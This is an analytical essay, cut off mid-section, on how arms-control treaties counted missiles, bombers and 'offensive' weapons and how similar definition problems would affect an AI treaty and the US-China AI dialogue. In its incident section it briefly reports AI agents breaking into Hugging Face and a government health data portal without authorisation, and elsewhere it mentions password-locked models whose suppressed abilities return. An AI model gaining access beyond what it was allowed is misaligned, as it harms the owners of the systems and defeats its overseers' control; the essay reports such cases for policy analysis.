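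The rule was the same for both sides, but the treaty's list of missiles shows that it affected the Soviet Union. All four Soviet types on the list had flown both with one warhead and with several, while the list mentions no single-warhead tests of the three American types. The Soviet Union did put a single large warhead on some of these missiles, and each of them still counted toward the ceiling. The rule was still reasonable, because a crew could change the front end of a missile inside its silo without a satellite detecting the difference.

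Counting launchers rather than warheads favoured the Soviet Union. An American Minuteman III with three warheads counted as one, and so did a Soviet SS-18 with ten. The 308 SS-18s could carry 3,080 warheads, nearly twice as many as all 550 Minuteman IIIs.

### The mixed fields at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk

A type rule works only if observers can tell the types of launcher apart. The Derazhnya and Pervomaysk missile fields in Ukraine had about 180 silos between them. Some held multiple-warhead SS-19s and others held older SS-11s, which counted as single-warhead missiles. American officials argued that the silos looked too similar from above and wanted to count them all as multiple-warhead launchers. The Soviet Union objected to including the single-warhead missiles. An American paper of November 1975, in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, still listed the verification of multiple-warhead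 missiles as unresolved.

The final treaty named the two fields and counted every silo in them as a multiple-warhead launcher. If 100 of the silos (an invented figure) had held SS-11s, which didn't belong in that category, they would still have used up 100 of the 820 places.

Soviet negotiators reportedly made a similar complaint about Malmstrom, an American base in Montana with 150 single-warhead Minuteman IIs and 50 Minuteman IIIs. The treaty has no clause about Malmstrom. The agreed data for November 1978, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, list 550 American multiple-warhead launchers on land, exactly the number of Minuteman IIIs. So the parties counted launchers at the two Soviet fields by their location, but those at Malmstrom by the missile they held. Washington could answer that it published far more about its missiles, so Moscow already knew which missile each silo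 held.

The clause probably did little to constrain the Soviet Union at first. The same data list 576 Soviet multiple-warhead launchers on land, well under the limit of 820. But the clause removed a reason to keep single-warhead missiles in those silos, since the silos would count as multiple-warhead launchers anyway. By 1990 every missile in the two fields had multiple warheads, though the Soviet Union may have planned this regardless. To avoid similar disputes, SALT II also required most new or rebuilt launchers to show from the outside which kind of missile they held.

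### How START I assigned warheads to missiles

START I, signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads. In the treaty, "warhead" meant a unit of account, not a physical object, according to the American government's commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*. The treaty used "reentry vehicle" for the object that a missile carries and releases.

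For existing missiles, the parties agreed on a number of warheads for each type. A new type would count as carrying the highest number of reentry vehicles in any of its flight tests, including simulated releases. With a few exceptions, each side had to broadcast its test measurements unencrypted so that the other could read them.

A state could still have tested a missile with a few warheads and later loaded more. To prevent this, the treaty set a minimum for most new types:

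$$n_{\min} = \left\lfloor \frac{0.4\,T}{w} \right\rfloor$$

Here $T$ is the missile's throw-weight, roughly its payload, and $w$ is the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on it. The brackets mean rounding down. A missile with a throw-weight of 1,100 kg and reentry vehicles of 100 kg would count as at least four warheads, because 40% of 1,100 divided by 100 is 4.4.

Modern missiles used about half their throw-weight for reentry vehicles, and a 50% rule would have set the minimum at five warheads. The Soviet negotiators insisted on 40% because some of their designs were less efficient. The lower figure kept the rule from assigning Soviet missiles more warheads than they could carry, but an efficient missile might then have room for one more than its minimum. START I gave each side the right to inspect the other's deployed missiles for extra warheads.

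The number of warheads counted for a missile type could be lowered, as it was for the Soviet SS-N-18, a submarine-launched missile. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to count each SS-N-18 as carrying seven warheads. In 1990 Moscow said it had reduced all of them to three and destroyed the platforms that held seven. The United States accepted the lower number, but counted the other four towards a limit on how many warheads each side could subtract in this way. For other missiles, a side that removed more than two warheads per missile had to destroy the old platform and fit a new one.

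### Bombers under START I and New START

Bombers got a much larger discount. The State Department's text of START I, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, counted an American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles as ten warheads, although it could carry up to 20, and a Soviet one as eight, although it could carry up to 16. These rates applied to the first 150 American bombers and the first 180 Soviet ones. Any others counted at the highest load for which their variant was equipped. A nuclear bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry.

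The American commentary gives the maximum number of missiles each side could leave uncounted on its cruise missile bombers: $150 \times (20-10) = 1{,}500$ for the United States and $180 \times (16-8) = 1{,}440$ for the Soviet Union. The two totals are close, but neither side had the bombers to reach its total. The Soviet Union had only about 160 heavy bombers of all kinds in 1990, and one version of the American B-52 carried only 12 missiles.

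The discount mattered more to the United States. Under START I's rules, bombers accounted for 2,353 American warheads and 855 Soviet ones in September 1990. The usual argument for the discount was that bombers, like cruise missiles, are too slow for a surprise attack, and that they have to get past air defences, which START I didn't limit. That was true of both countries' bombers, but the discount helped the country that had more of them. The Soviet side complained that the rule undercounted cruise missiles, so the two sides compromised by counting bombers beyond the first 150 at their full load.

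New START, signed in 2010, counted missiles and bombers differently. According to the text in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, a missile counted as the number of reentry vehicles actually on it, which inspectors could check. Each deployed heavy bomber counted as one warhead, though it could carry far more. This still gave a higher figure than counting actual loads, which would have been near zero because neither country normally kept nuclear weapons on its bombers.

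Suppose the United States has 50 bombers equipped for 20 cruise missiles each and ten that carry 16 bombs each.

| | START I | New START | Real capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cruise missile bombers | 500 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 10 bombers with bombs only | 10 | 10 | 160 |
| Total | 510 | 60 | 1,160 |

The total falls by 88% between the two treaties without anyone removing a weapon. The State Department's fact sheet *Central Warhead and Delivery Vehicle Limits of the New START Treaty* describes the limit of 1,550 warheads as 74% lower than START I's. The arithmetic is correct, but it compares two different units. A critical essay, New Paradigms Forum's *The "New START" Agreement*, argues that the bomber rule might let the parties comply without reducing their deployed warheads at all. Each bomber also used up one of the 700 deployed missiles and bombers that the treaty allowed, which limited the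 rule's effect. The rule was also less one-sided than it would have been in 1978, when the United States had 574 heavy bombers and the Soviet Union had 156.

The two countries extended New START in February 2021 for the five years its text permitted, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Donald Trump called for a new treaty instead. A few days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

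Neither side can properly check a promise of that kind without inspectors. A count of actual reentry vehicles is more accurate than a type rule, but only if inspectors can look inside the missiles. The two sides could check compliance with SALT II's cruder rule using only satellites and records of test flights.

### What counts as one AI model

A treaty on AI would face the same problem, because outsiders can't tell what a model can do by looking at its weights. The treaty would also have to define what counts as one model. During training, a developer regularly saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, which differ slightly from one another. After the main training run, the developer fine-tunes the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, perhaps to follow instructions or write code. One run can lead to dozens of versions.

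If a treaty treated every different file as a separate model, a developer could change one weight and claim to have a new one. If it grouped models by behaviour, the parties would have to agree on how similar two models must be. It could also group them by ancestry, counting all versions that started from the same large training run as one type. Ancestry is easier to define, but the developer's own records are the main evidence for it.

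An AI type rule could follow SALT II. If any version of a model had shown a dangerous ability in a test, every version from the same training run would count as having it. The reason would also be similar. Experiments with password-locked models showed that a little further training can restore an ability that a developer has suppressed.

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are a good test of such a rule because Anthropic describes them as one model with different safeguards. Suppose each is tested with its own safeguards on, and only Mythos exceeds a treaty's threshold for dangerous skills. The type rule would still count both as over the threshold. Anthropic could object that outsiders can't remove Fable's safeguards, but a rival government would care more about anyone who held the weights, for whom the two products are the same.

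The START I record supports the rival's position. The SS-N-18 got its lower warhead count after the Soviet Union said it had destroyed the parts that made the higher count possible, whereas a company can change the safeguards on a hosted model whenever it likes. START I did let bombers without cruise missiles count separately from others of the same type, but only if inspectors could tell them apart. Nobody can see from outside which safeguards a server applies.

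Counting Fable and Mythos as one model could sometimes help Anthropic, though. If a treaty allowed each country three powerful models, counting these two as one would leave room for two more. Developers would want a broad definition of "one model" when a treaty limits the number of models and a narrow one when it limits what each model can do.

### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act puts duties on a model's provider, so the EU had to decide when a modified model counts as new. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model remains the same model whatever its original developer does to it after the large training run. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the company can't find out the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold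 instead, which is about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations for a model with systemic risk.

A third of the original model's computation is a lot for a modification. DeepSeek made R1, a reasoning model, by training its V3 model further. The company reported that this took about 147,000 chip-hours, roughly 5% of the 2.79 million used for V3. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 39.2% for V3. If another company had done the same work on V3, the result would not have counted as a new model under the guidelines.

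The Commission had a practical reason to set the figure high, because thousands of small companies adapt existing models and few could carry out a full provider's duties. The guidelines determine only which company has those duties, so a large change that doesn't count as a new model may not matter much. But in a treaty that banned models above some level of ability, the same rule would let a permitted model become much more capable without a new assessment.

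### Distillation

Distillation, or training one model on another's output, makes ancestry harder to define. In the original method, the new model (the student) learns to match the probability that the existing one (the teacher) gives to every possible output. For an input $x$, it minimises

$$-\sum_y p_T(y \mid x)\,\log p_S(y \mid x)$$

where $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to output $y$. This expression is smallest when the two match. An outsider who can only send questions to the teacher usually sees its answers and not its probabilities, but can collect many answers and train the student on them. The student may have none of the teacher's weights.

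DeepSeek did this with its own R1, using about 800,000 examples to train six smaller models from Alibaba, a Chinese company, and Meta, an American one. After distillation, an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on the same mathematics competition. It scored only 47% when DeepSeek instead trained it by trial and error, as it had R1. The models built on Meta's would count as versions of an American model under a rule based on weights, but as versions of a Chinese model under a rule based on training data.

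The United States and China already disagree about distillation. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The White House's science office made a broader accusation against Chinese companies that April, and China's embassy rejected it. DeepSeek has said that V3's training data contained web pages with text from OpenAI's models, but that the company didn't include this text deliberately.

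Both the accusation and the denial could be partly true, and a treaty body would struggle to settle the dispute. The company that owns the teacher model holds the records of who used it and what they asked, so the main evidence would come from the accuser. AI-written text is also common on the web, so almost any new model learns something from older ones. The parties would have to decide how much copied material makes a model a derivative.

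Suppose a treaty limits each model to $10 \times 10^{24}$ operations of training compute. Three developers make models of similar ability, and the second and third start from a model that took $12 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train. The figures below are in units of $10^{24}$ operations.

| How the developer makes its model | Its own training | Total if derivatives count separately | Total if derivatives count with the original |
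|---|---|---|---|
| Trains it from the beginning | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Fine-tunes a published model | 1 | 1 | 13 |
| Distils from a teacher | 3 | 3 | 15 |

The first developer exceeds the limit under both rules. The other two exceed it only if their models inherit the original's computation. Separate counting therefore favours developers who build on other people's work over those who do the first large training run, and counting inherited computation does the reverse. If the American accusations are right, separate counting would give the Chinese developers an advantage over the companies they copied. But American companies also distil their own largest models into smaller, cheaper ones, so the inherited count would cover many of their products too.

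Combined counting is a particular problem for developers that publish their weights. Anyone can make derivatives of their models, so a treaty that attributed every version to the original developer would hold it responsible for work it doesn't control. Under a cap on the number of models, combined counting would help these developers instead, since a model and all its derivatives would count as one.

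### Many copies working together

One set of weights can also run as thousands of copies at once. In some systems, copies of a model, usually called agents when they act on their own, divide up a task and pass each other results. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that Claude Opus 4, directing several copies of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, did 90% better than Opus 4 alone on an internal research test. Such multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. A treaty that counted models would count two in this system, however many copies it ran.

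Counting the copies directly would be difficult because their number can change from minute to minute. A treaty could instead assign each data centre the largest number that it could run, as START I assigned warheads to a missile from its throw-weight. If a chip can produce 1,000 tokens a second and an agent needs 50, each chip supports 20 agents, and a data centre with 10,000 chips would count as 200,000. (These are invented figures.)

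The count depends on which model the parties assume. A smaller model needs less computation for each token, so the same chips could run more copies, though each would be less capable. Counting possible copies would also currently burden the United States more than China, because American companies have more advanced chips. The United States could reply that most of those chips serve ordinary customers and will never run as one coordinated group. China could answer that the same chips could start working together within minutes, whereas arming an empty bomber takes hours.

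## Which words name the thing limited: "offensive" weapons, "heavy" missiles and "superintelligence"

A treaty's units, thresholds and counting rules apply only to what the treaty names, so governments also argue about names. A government can agree to restrict "offensive" weapons and then insist that its rival's weapons are the offensive ones. It can also define a weapon so narrowly that almost nothing fits, or leave a word undefined and decide later what it covers.

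### "Offensive" weapons at Geneva in 1932

The World Disarmament Conference opened in Geneva in February 1932 with delegates from about 60 states. They disagreed about how large each country's forces should be relative to the others', so the British foreign secretary, John Simon, and others promoted "qualitative disarmament", in which states would give up the kinds of weapon that help an attacker most. If nobody could break through a defended frontier, everyone would be safer, even if the armies stayed the same size.

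The conference accepted the principle on 22 April. It asked expert commissions for land, sea and air to identify the weapons that were most specifically offensive, most effective against national defence, or most threatening to civilians. The delegations gave very different answers about tanks.

| Delegation | Tanks it wanted to abolish | Its own tanks |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | All | None, because the Treaty of Versailles forbade them |
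| United States | All | Very few built since the First World War |
| Britain | Those above 20 tons, and in 1933 those above 16 | A new medium tank of about 16 tons |
| France | Reportedly only those above about 70 tons | A heavy tank of about 69 tons |

The French based their figure on the argument that only a very heavy tank could attack modern concrete fortifications, which France was then building along its border with Germany. That argument fits the test of effectiveness against national defence. But a country without such fortifications had good reason to fear a 16-ton tank, so the weight at which a tank became offensive depended on the defences it would face.

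Germany's argument was self-interested, but it also had merit. In 1919 the victors had forbidden Germany to have tanks, submarines and military aircraft, and had described German disarmament as the first step towards a general limitation of arms. German delegates said the victors had therefore already listed the offensive weapons and should now give them up too, which would have required no further disarmament by Germany.

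The United States and Britain, which had the strongest battle fleets, denied that battleships were specifically offensive. They wanted to abolish submarines, which had sunk merchant ships and drowned civilians in the First World War. France, Japan and many smaller naval powers replied that submarines were a weak navy's cheapest way to defend its coast. Countries with few modern battleships pointed out that battleships could bombard a coast or enforce a blockade far from home. Japan added aircraft carriers to the list of offensive ships, since an American fleet crossing the Pacific would bring its planes on them. Italy offered to give up both battleships and submarines if the others did the same.

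Most of these claims were partly true. A submarine can protect a harbour or starve an island, and an army that has lost territory needs tanks to retake it. The word "offensive" does have some meaning, since a gun set in concrete can't be used to invade a neighbour. But most of the weapons that governments cared about could be used for both attack and defence, and each delegation described the use that suited it.

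In July 1932 the conference resolved to limit the weight of tanks but didn't agree on a number. In March 1933 Britain proposed a draft treaty with a limit of 16 tons, the weight of its own new tank. The draft would also have abolished bombing from the air, except for "police purposes in certain outlying regions". Britain was using bombers this way in its empire. Germany, under Hitler, left the conference that October, and the talks faded out in 1934 without a treaty.

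The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited tanks. Its definition of a battle tank relied on features that an inspector could measure, including a weight of at least 16.5 tonnes and a gun of at least 75 mm. The parties had agreed that they wanted fewer tanks, so they didn't need to settle whether a tank was offensive.

### China's five features of an autonomous weapon

Since 2014, governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and some other weapons. In April 2018, China submitted a position paper that proposed five basic features for such a weapon.

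| Feature | What it means in China's paper |
|---|---|
| Lethality | The weapon carries enough explosive, or has other means, to kill |
| Autonomy | No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task |
| Impossibility of termination | Once the weapon has started, nobody can stop it |
| Indiscriminate effect | It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets |
| Evolution | It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expected |

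According to the paper, a definition should include these features without being limited to them, so a weapon would need all five to qualify, and perhaps others. Each added condition can only shrink the category. If half of all planned weapons had each feature, and the features were independent, only one weapon in 32 would have all five ($0.5^5 \approx 3\%$).

Critics say the real share is close to zero, because armed forces don't want some of these features. A commander has little use for a weapon that nobody can call off and that might kill his own troops. The laws of war already prohibit weapons that can't distinguish soldiers from civilians. Around the time of the paper, the Chinese delegation said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. Elsa Kania, an American analyst of the Chinese armed forces, called this approach strategic ambiguity. China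 could support a ban in public while its armed forces continued to work on autonomous weapons that lacked one of the five features.

China said it wanted to separate fully autonomous weapons from the automated ones that many countries already had, and it warned against prejudging the outcome in ways that might hold back AI technology. It had earlier pointed to the protocol on blinding lasers as a model. That protocol bans lasers designed to blind people permanently, but not the lasers that soldiers use to measure distance. A narrow ban that every major power accepts may do more good than a broad one that they refuse to sign, but only if someone would otherwise have built the banned weapon.

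In 2022 China proposed two categories. An "unacceptable" weapon would have essentially the same five features. An "acceptable" weapon would always remain under human control, allow people to suspend it at any time, and be used in compliance with the laws of war. Many weapons would fit neither description. For example, a drone that can't learn and that nobody can recall would fall outside the "acceptable" category because people can't suspend it, and outside the "unacceptable" category because it doesn't evolve.

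The United States defines the weapons far more broadly. A Defense Department directive covers any system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive doesn't ban these weapons, but it requires senior officials to review many of them before development and again before use. At Geneva, American delegates have argued that existing law already governs autonomous weapons.

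Russia has also opposed new binding rules. Its working papers define an autonomous weapon as an unmanned device "other than ordnance" that carries out missions without any operator involvement. The ordnance exception could exclude drones that explode on their targets, which Russia has used in large numbers in Ukraine. The table applies the three definitions to simplified cases.

| Weapon | United States | Russia | China |
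|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles automatically while a sailor supervises | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| An exploding drone that picks its own target and that its owner can recall | Covered | Probably not, if it counts as ordnance | Not covered |
| An armed ground robot that works without an operator but has an off switch | Covered | Probably covered | Not covered |
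| A machine that kills at random, keeps learning and can't be switched off | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The broad American definition has little downside for the United States because it leads to a review by American officials. If it became the basis for an international ban, Washington would have a strong reason to narrow it.

### "Negotiate" and "elaborate"

Governments also argued about how to word their own task. The convention's 128 parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to review it and decide what to do about autonomous weapons. The October before, 163 states at the United Nations had supported a call to negotiate an instrument on them. But the convention works by consensus, so a single party can block a proposal. AFP reported in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) that the United States and Russia were among the countries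 reluctant to be constrained.

The conference president, Swiss diplomat Julien Thoni, said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". The parties agreed instead to launch the "elaboration" of an international instrument over the next two years. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, relying on the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reported the replacement word as "develop". The difference probably comes from translation, since the French *élaborer* can mean either.

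A state that agrees to "negotiate" an instrument accepts that it is bargaining over commitments, while one that agrees to "elaborate" an instrument can still say it is only helping to write a text. Anews, a Turkish news channel, reported that the group of government experts doing the work will recommend in 2028 what legal form the text should take, so it may never bind anyone. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called the mandate "watered-down". The new wording still goes somewhat further than the experts' previous mandate, which was to formulate "elements" of an instrument.

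The parties haven't adopted a binding definition of the weapons. A draft the experts discussed in 2025 described a system that can identify or select a target and engage it without a human user intervening in those tasks. This description is close to the American directive and far from China's five features. Anews reported that, by the time of the conference, the experts had reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument.

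A broad description is easier to accept while it has no consequences. Thoni told AFP that the next stage should work out which weapons the laws of war forbid and which ones states may keep but should regulate. Governments could then argue over definitions at the line between those two groups. A government that accepts the broad description for the instrument as a whole could still propose something like China's list to define the forbidden group.

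### "Heavy" missiles in SALT I

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the first SALT agreements, one of which limited the number of missile launchers for five years. American officials feared that the Soviet Union's larger missiles would eventually carry enough accurate warheads to destroy American missiles in their silos, so they wanted to limit their number. The agreement banned both sides from converting launchers for "light" intercontinental missiles into launchers for modern "heavy" ones, but it didn't define "heavy".

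The American delegation had asked for a definition of a heavy intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and the Soviet delegation had refused. On the day of the signing, the Americans issued a statement of their own regretting the refusal. They said they would treat a missile as heavy if its volume was "significantly greater than that of the largest light ICBM now operational on either side" (Heritage Foundation, *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, 1978). The largest light missile was the Soviet SS-11, at 69 cubic metres, and the United States told Moscow that it would draw the line at 70.

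In early 1975 the United States established that the Soviet Union was replacing SS-11s with the SS-19. The new missile had a volume of about 100 cubic metres, 45% more than the SS-11, and could carry six warheads. Under the American statement it was clearly a heavy missile. But the State Department concluded in 1978 that the SS-19 hadn't violated the agreement, because Soviet negotiators had made clear throughout the talks that they rejected the American definition.

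The law of treaties supports that conclusion. Under the Vienna Convention of 1969, which codified the rules, a document that one party issues when it signs a treaty counts as part of the treaty's context only if the other parties accept it as such. The Soviet Union had tried the same thing in May 1972, when it declared that it could build more missile submarines if America's NATO allies did. The United States rejected the claim. Brezhnev's delegation later used the same defence over the Backfire, saying that Carter's reading of the Soviet promise didn't bind Moscow.

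The two sides had agreed on a limit for silos. Neither could significantly increase a silo's dimensions, which they took to mean by more than "10-15 percent". But they didn't say whether this applied to one dimension or to each. A silo is roughly a cylinder with diameter $d$ and depth $h$, so its volume is

$$V = \frac{\pi}{4}d^2h$$

| Change to the silo | Increase in volume |
|---|---|
| 15% deeper | 15% |
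| 15% wider | 32% |
| 15% deeper and wider | 52% |

Paul Nitze, one of the American negotiators, told Congress in 1972 that the limit allowed a 15% increase in only one of the silo's dimensions, or possibly a combination of the two. But limiting the size of the silo was a poor substitute for limiting the size of the missile. A silo normally needs space around the missile for the engine's exhaust, but it needs much less if compressed gas pushes the missile out before the engine starts, a method called cold launch. The Heritage Foundation quotes an estimate that this could increase the usable diameter by up to half, which would make room for a missile with more than twice the volume. The SS-19 didn't use cold launch, and American intelligence still found no silo that broke the agreed limit.

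When Moscow refused the definition, it probably knew it was protecting the SS-19. The missile first flew in April 1973, less than a year after the signing, so its designers must have known its approximate size during the talks. The Heritage Foundation argues that the gaps in the agreement came from Soviet interest in weapons under development or close to testing. That seems right, though the American negotiators also knew about the gap and signed anyway. They got a freeze on the number of launchers at a time when the Soviet Union was building them quickly.

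In 1979, SALT II finally defined a heavy missile as one with a greater launch weight or throw-weight than the heaviest light missile then in service. That missile was the SS-19, which the United States had once called heavy.

A unilateral definition can also restrict the government that issues it. Six days before the signing in 1972, the Americans, worried about Soviet mobile missiles, declared that deploying land-based ones would be inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. Within a few years, American planners were considering mobile missiles for their own forces.

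### AI or SI

The US and Chinese governments have begun to discuss AI without a shared name for it. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold a government dialogue on what Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) calls artificial intelligence. On 21 September, three days before their summit in Washington, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was "going to be called the U.S.-China AI Dialogue", according to the L.A. Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026).

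Trump preferred "super intelligence", or SI, because he thought the word "artificial" made intelligence sound fake. Four days after Bessent's remark, the White House used the new name in its published account of the summit.

| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose of the new channel | Communication about SI incidents | Communication about AI incidents |
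| The term "super intelligence" | Both countries agreed to use it | China "respects the US side's wording" |

The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) gives the American wording, and The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* gives the Chinese names. Mint, an Indian newspaper, reports the ministry's comment on the term. The comment was careful, since a government can respect another's wording without adopting it.

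The difference is harmless so far, because both governments seem to mean the same technology. VOA, the American government's broadcaster, tells readers that SI is "commonly known as artificial intelligence". But many researchers use "superintelligence" for something much narrower. A public statement in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence, which it described as AI that could "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A model could be extremely dangerous in one field, such as breaking into computers, and still not fit that description. The word "all" excludes systems much as China's list of five features does.

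Suppose a later agreement forbids either country to deploy "dangerous superintelligence" and leaves the term undefined. Each government could apply the broad meaning to its rival's models and the narrow one to its own. The Vienna Convention would be of limited help. Under its rules for treaties with equally valid texts in two languages, interpreters presume that the terms mean the same in both and, if they don't, choose the meaning that best reconciles them. An English text about superintelligence and a Chinese text about artificial intelligence would be difficult to reconcile.

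Translation also makes the other side's warnings harder to interpret. Shortly before the two presidents met again in November, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could threaten human survival in an "intelligence explosion". In English, the term usually means that AI systems improve themselves faster and faster. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) explains that some Chinese readers take the original phrase more loosely, as something closer to "intelligence burst". It isn't clear how many of the journal's readers would understand it in the English sense.

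### Minimal guardrails

Trump also changed what he meant by "guardrail". On the morning of the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice and its power to enforce existing American law. On 20 November, after meeting Xi at a summit of Asian and Pacific countries in Shenzhen, he announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he did not say what these would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

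Trump also told NBC that he and Xi thought guardrails were a good thing, at least on a minimal basis. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he answered, "we didn't get into definitions", according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*, which credits Reuters. jacquesthibs notes that China's record of the meeting is short and adds little.

Leaders often agree on a phrase and let officials work out what it means, so the missing definition isn't a failure in itself. But they may make the phrase sound like a commitment before anyone knows what it requires. The understanding on military AI has the same weakness. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that without clearly defined limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. A commander who approves every recommendation within two seconds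 is still formally involved in the decision.

### What counts as an incident

The communication channel is the most concrete result of the talks, but neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident. Berkowitz reported in September that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, asked whether "incident" covered a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI, or a market crash.

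Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* proposed different tests. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm. The two tests differ on most of the following cases.

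| Event | Unauthorised access by an agent | Serious physical or economic harm |
|---|---|---|
| An agent enters a company's servers during a test and damages nothing | Counts | Doesn't count |
| An agent accidentally shuts down a hospital's computers | Counts | Counts |
| AI trading programs cause a market crash | Doesn't count | Counts |
| A company trains its model on a rival's answers without permission | Probably doesn't count | Disputed |

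The last case is distillation, which the United States could call a serious economic harm. China would probably not agree to a definition that required it to report its own companies for something it denies they did.

A test based on unauthorised access would currently require more notifications from Washington than from Beijing. The best-known cases involve OpenAI's agents, which broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July and, according to Australia, into a government health data portal. OpenAI and outside investigators published reports on the Hugging Face attack, but if a Chinese developer's agents had done something similar and the company had kept quiet, the public might not know. Triolo points out that both governments would first have to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise the test would mainly burden the country whose companies disclose more.

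A hotline can work without a precise definition. The 1963 agreement that set up the hotline between Washington and Moscow said only that it was for use "in time of emergency", and the two governments used it during the Middle East war of 1967. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, describes a similar need in AI. If American AI agents got into sensitive Chinese systems by accident, Washington would have to convince Beijing that the intrusion wasn't a deliberate attack, and each government would have its own reasons to call.

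An obligation to report is different, because a government may prefer to keep quiet. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to notify each other of nuclear accidents, they described the event more closely, as one that involved the possible detonation of a nuclear weapon and created a risk of nuclear war. AI incidents are harder to describe this closely, because a government that finds an intruder in its computers may not know whether an AI agent, a criminal or a foreign intelligence service is responsible. A report would also reveal to the rival what a country's models can do, which gives both sides a reason to keep the definition narrow.

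### A Chinese proposal for shared risk terms

Shortly after the September summit, Liu Chong proposed that the two countries begin with shared terms for AI risks. He directs a research centre at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), which has links to China's Ministry of State Security, so his proposal gives some idea of official thinking but isn't government policy. The South China Morning Post reported the proposal, and the Korean journalist 최 summarised that report in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*.

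Liu argues that AI develops too quickly for anyone to fix a clear boundary between safe and dangerous. In place of an abstract "red line", he wants a system in which the two countries adjust their response as the risk changes. To do that, they would need common answers to at least these questions:

- How much independent action by an AI system counts as dangerous autonomy?
- Which kinds of behaviour by a model count as a security incident?
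- At what point should growing risk lead developers to slow or stop training?

He says the countries wouldn't have to adopt the same industrial policy or share core technology and model weights, and could go on competing.

His objection to a single red line is partly right, because the capability that a fixed compute threshold corresponds to changes as training methods improve. But in his last question he asks for something very like a red line. If the two countries agreed on when training must stop, they would have set a limit, and the leader would probably reach it first. If they agreed only to adjust their response, neither could easily show that the other had broken the agreement. A flexible system may suit a country that expects its position to improve and doesn't want to fix the terms now.

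The two countries have some unofficial experience with shared vocabulary. In February 2025 scholars from Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Brookings Institution met in Munich and exchanged 20 terms related to AI risk. Each side then wrote its own definitions of nine of them, according to *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) by CISS, the Tsinghua centre that ran the Chinese side. Each side had published three reports on AI terms by June 2026, according to 肖, 孙 and colleagues (2026) in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*.

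Writing separate definitions shows where the two sides differ before anything depends on the definitions. But the American negotiators of 1972 knew that Moscow disagreed with them about heavy missiles, and the Soviet Union still deployed the SS-19. A glossary would constrain the two governments only if they later put its definitions into a text that both accepted.

Liu also argues in his proposal that American companies should take the lead in disclosing risks, because many leading American models are closed, meaning that their developers don't publish the weights, and this increases outside concern. Americans who worry about Chinese models often complain that the weights are public. Both concerns are reasonable, but each side worries most about the kind of model its rival mainly builds, as with tanks and submarines in 1932.

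## How a one-sided choice enters a formal AI specification

Two governments can share a glossary and still disagree about what its words cover. A safety specification leaves less room for that, because a computer has to check it, so the drafters must turn each word into a condition or a number. A typical requirement might be that in world model $W$, the probability that system $S$ causes harm $H$ within time $T$ is at most $p$:

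$$\Pr_W[\,S \text{ causes } H \text{ within } T\,] \le p$$

The formula applies to both sides in the same way. Any advantage comes from how the drafters define its terms.

### The choices behind each symbol

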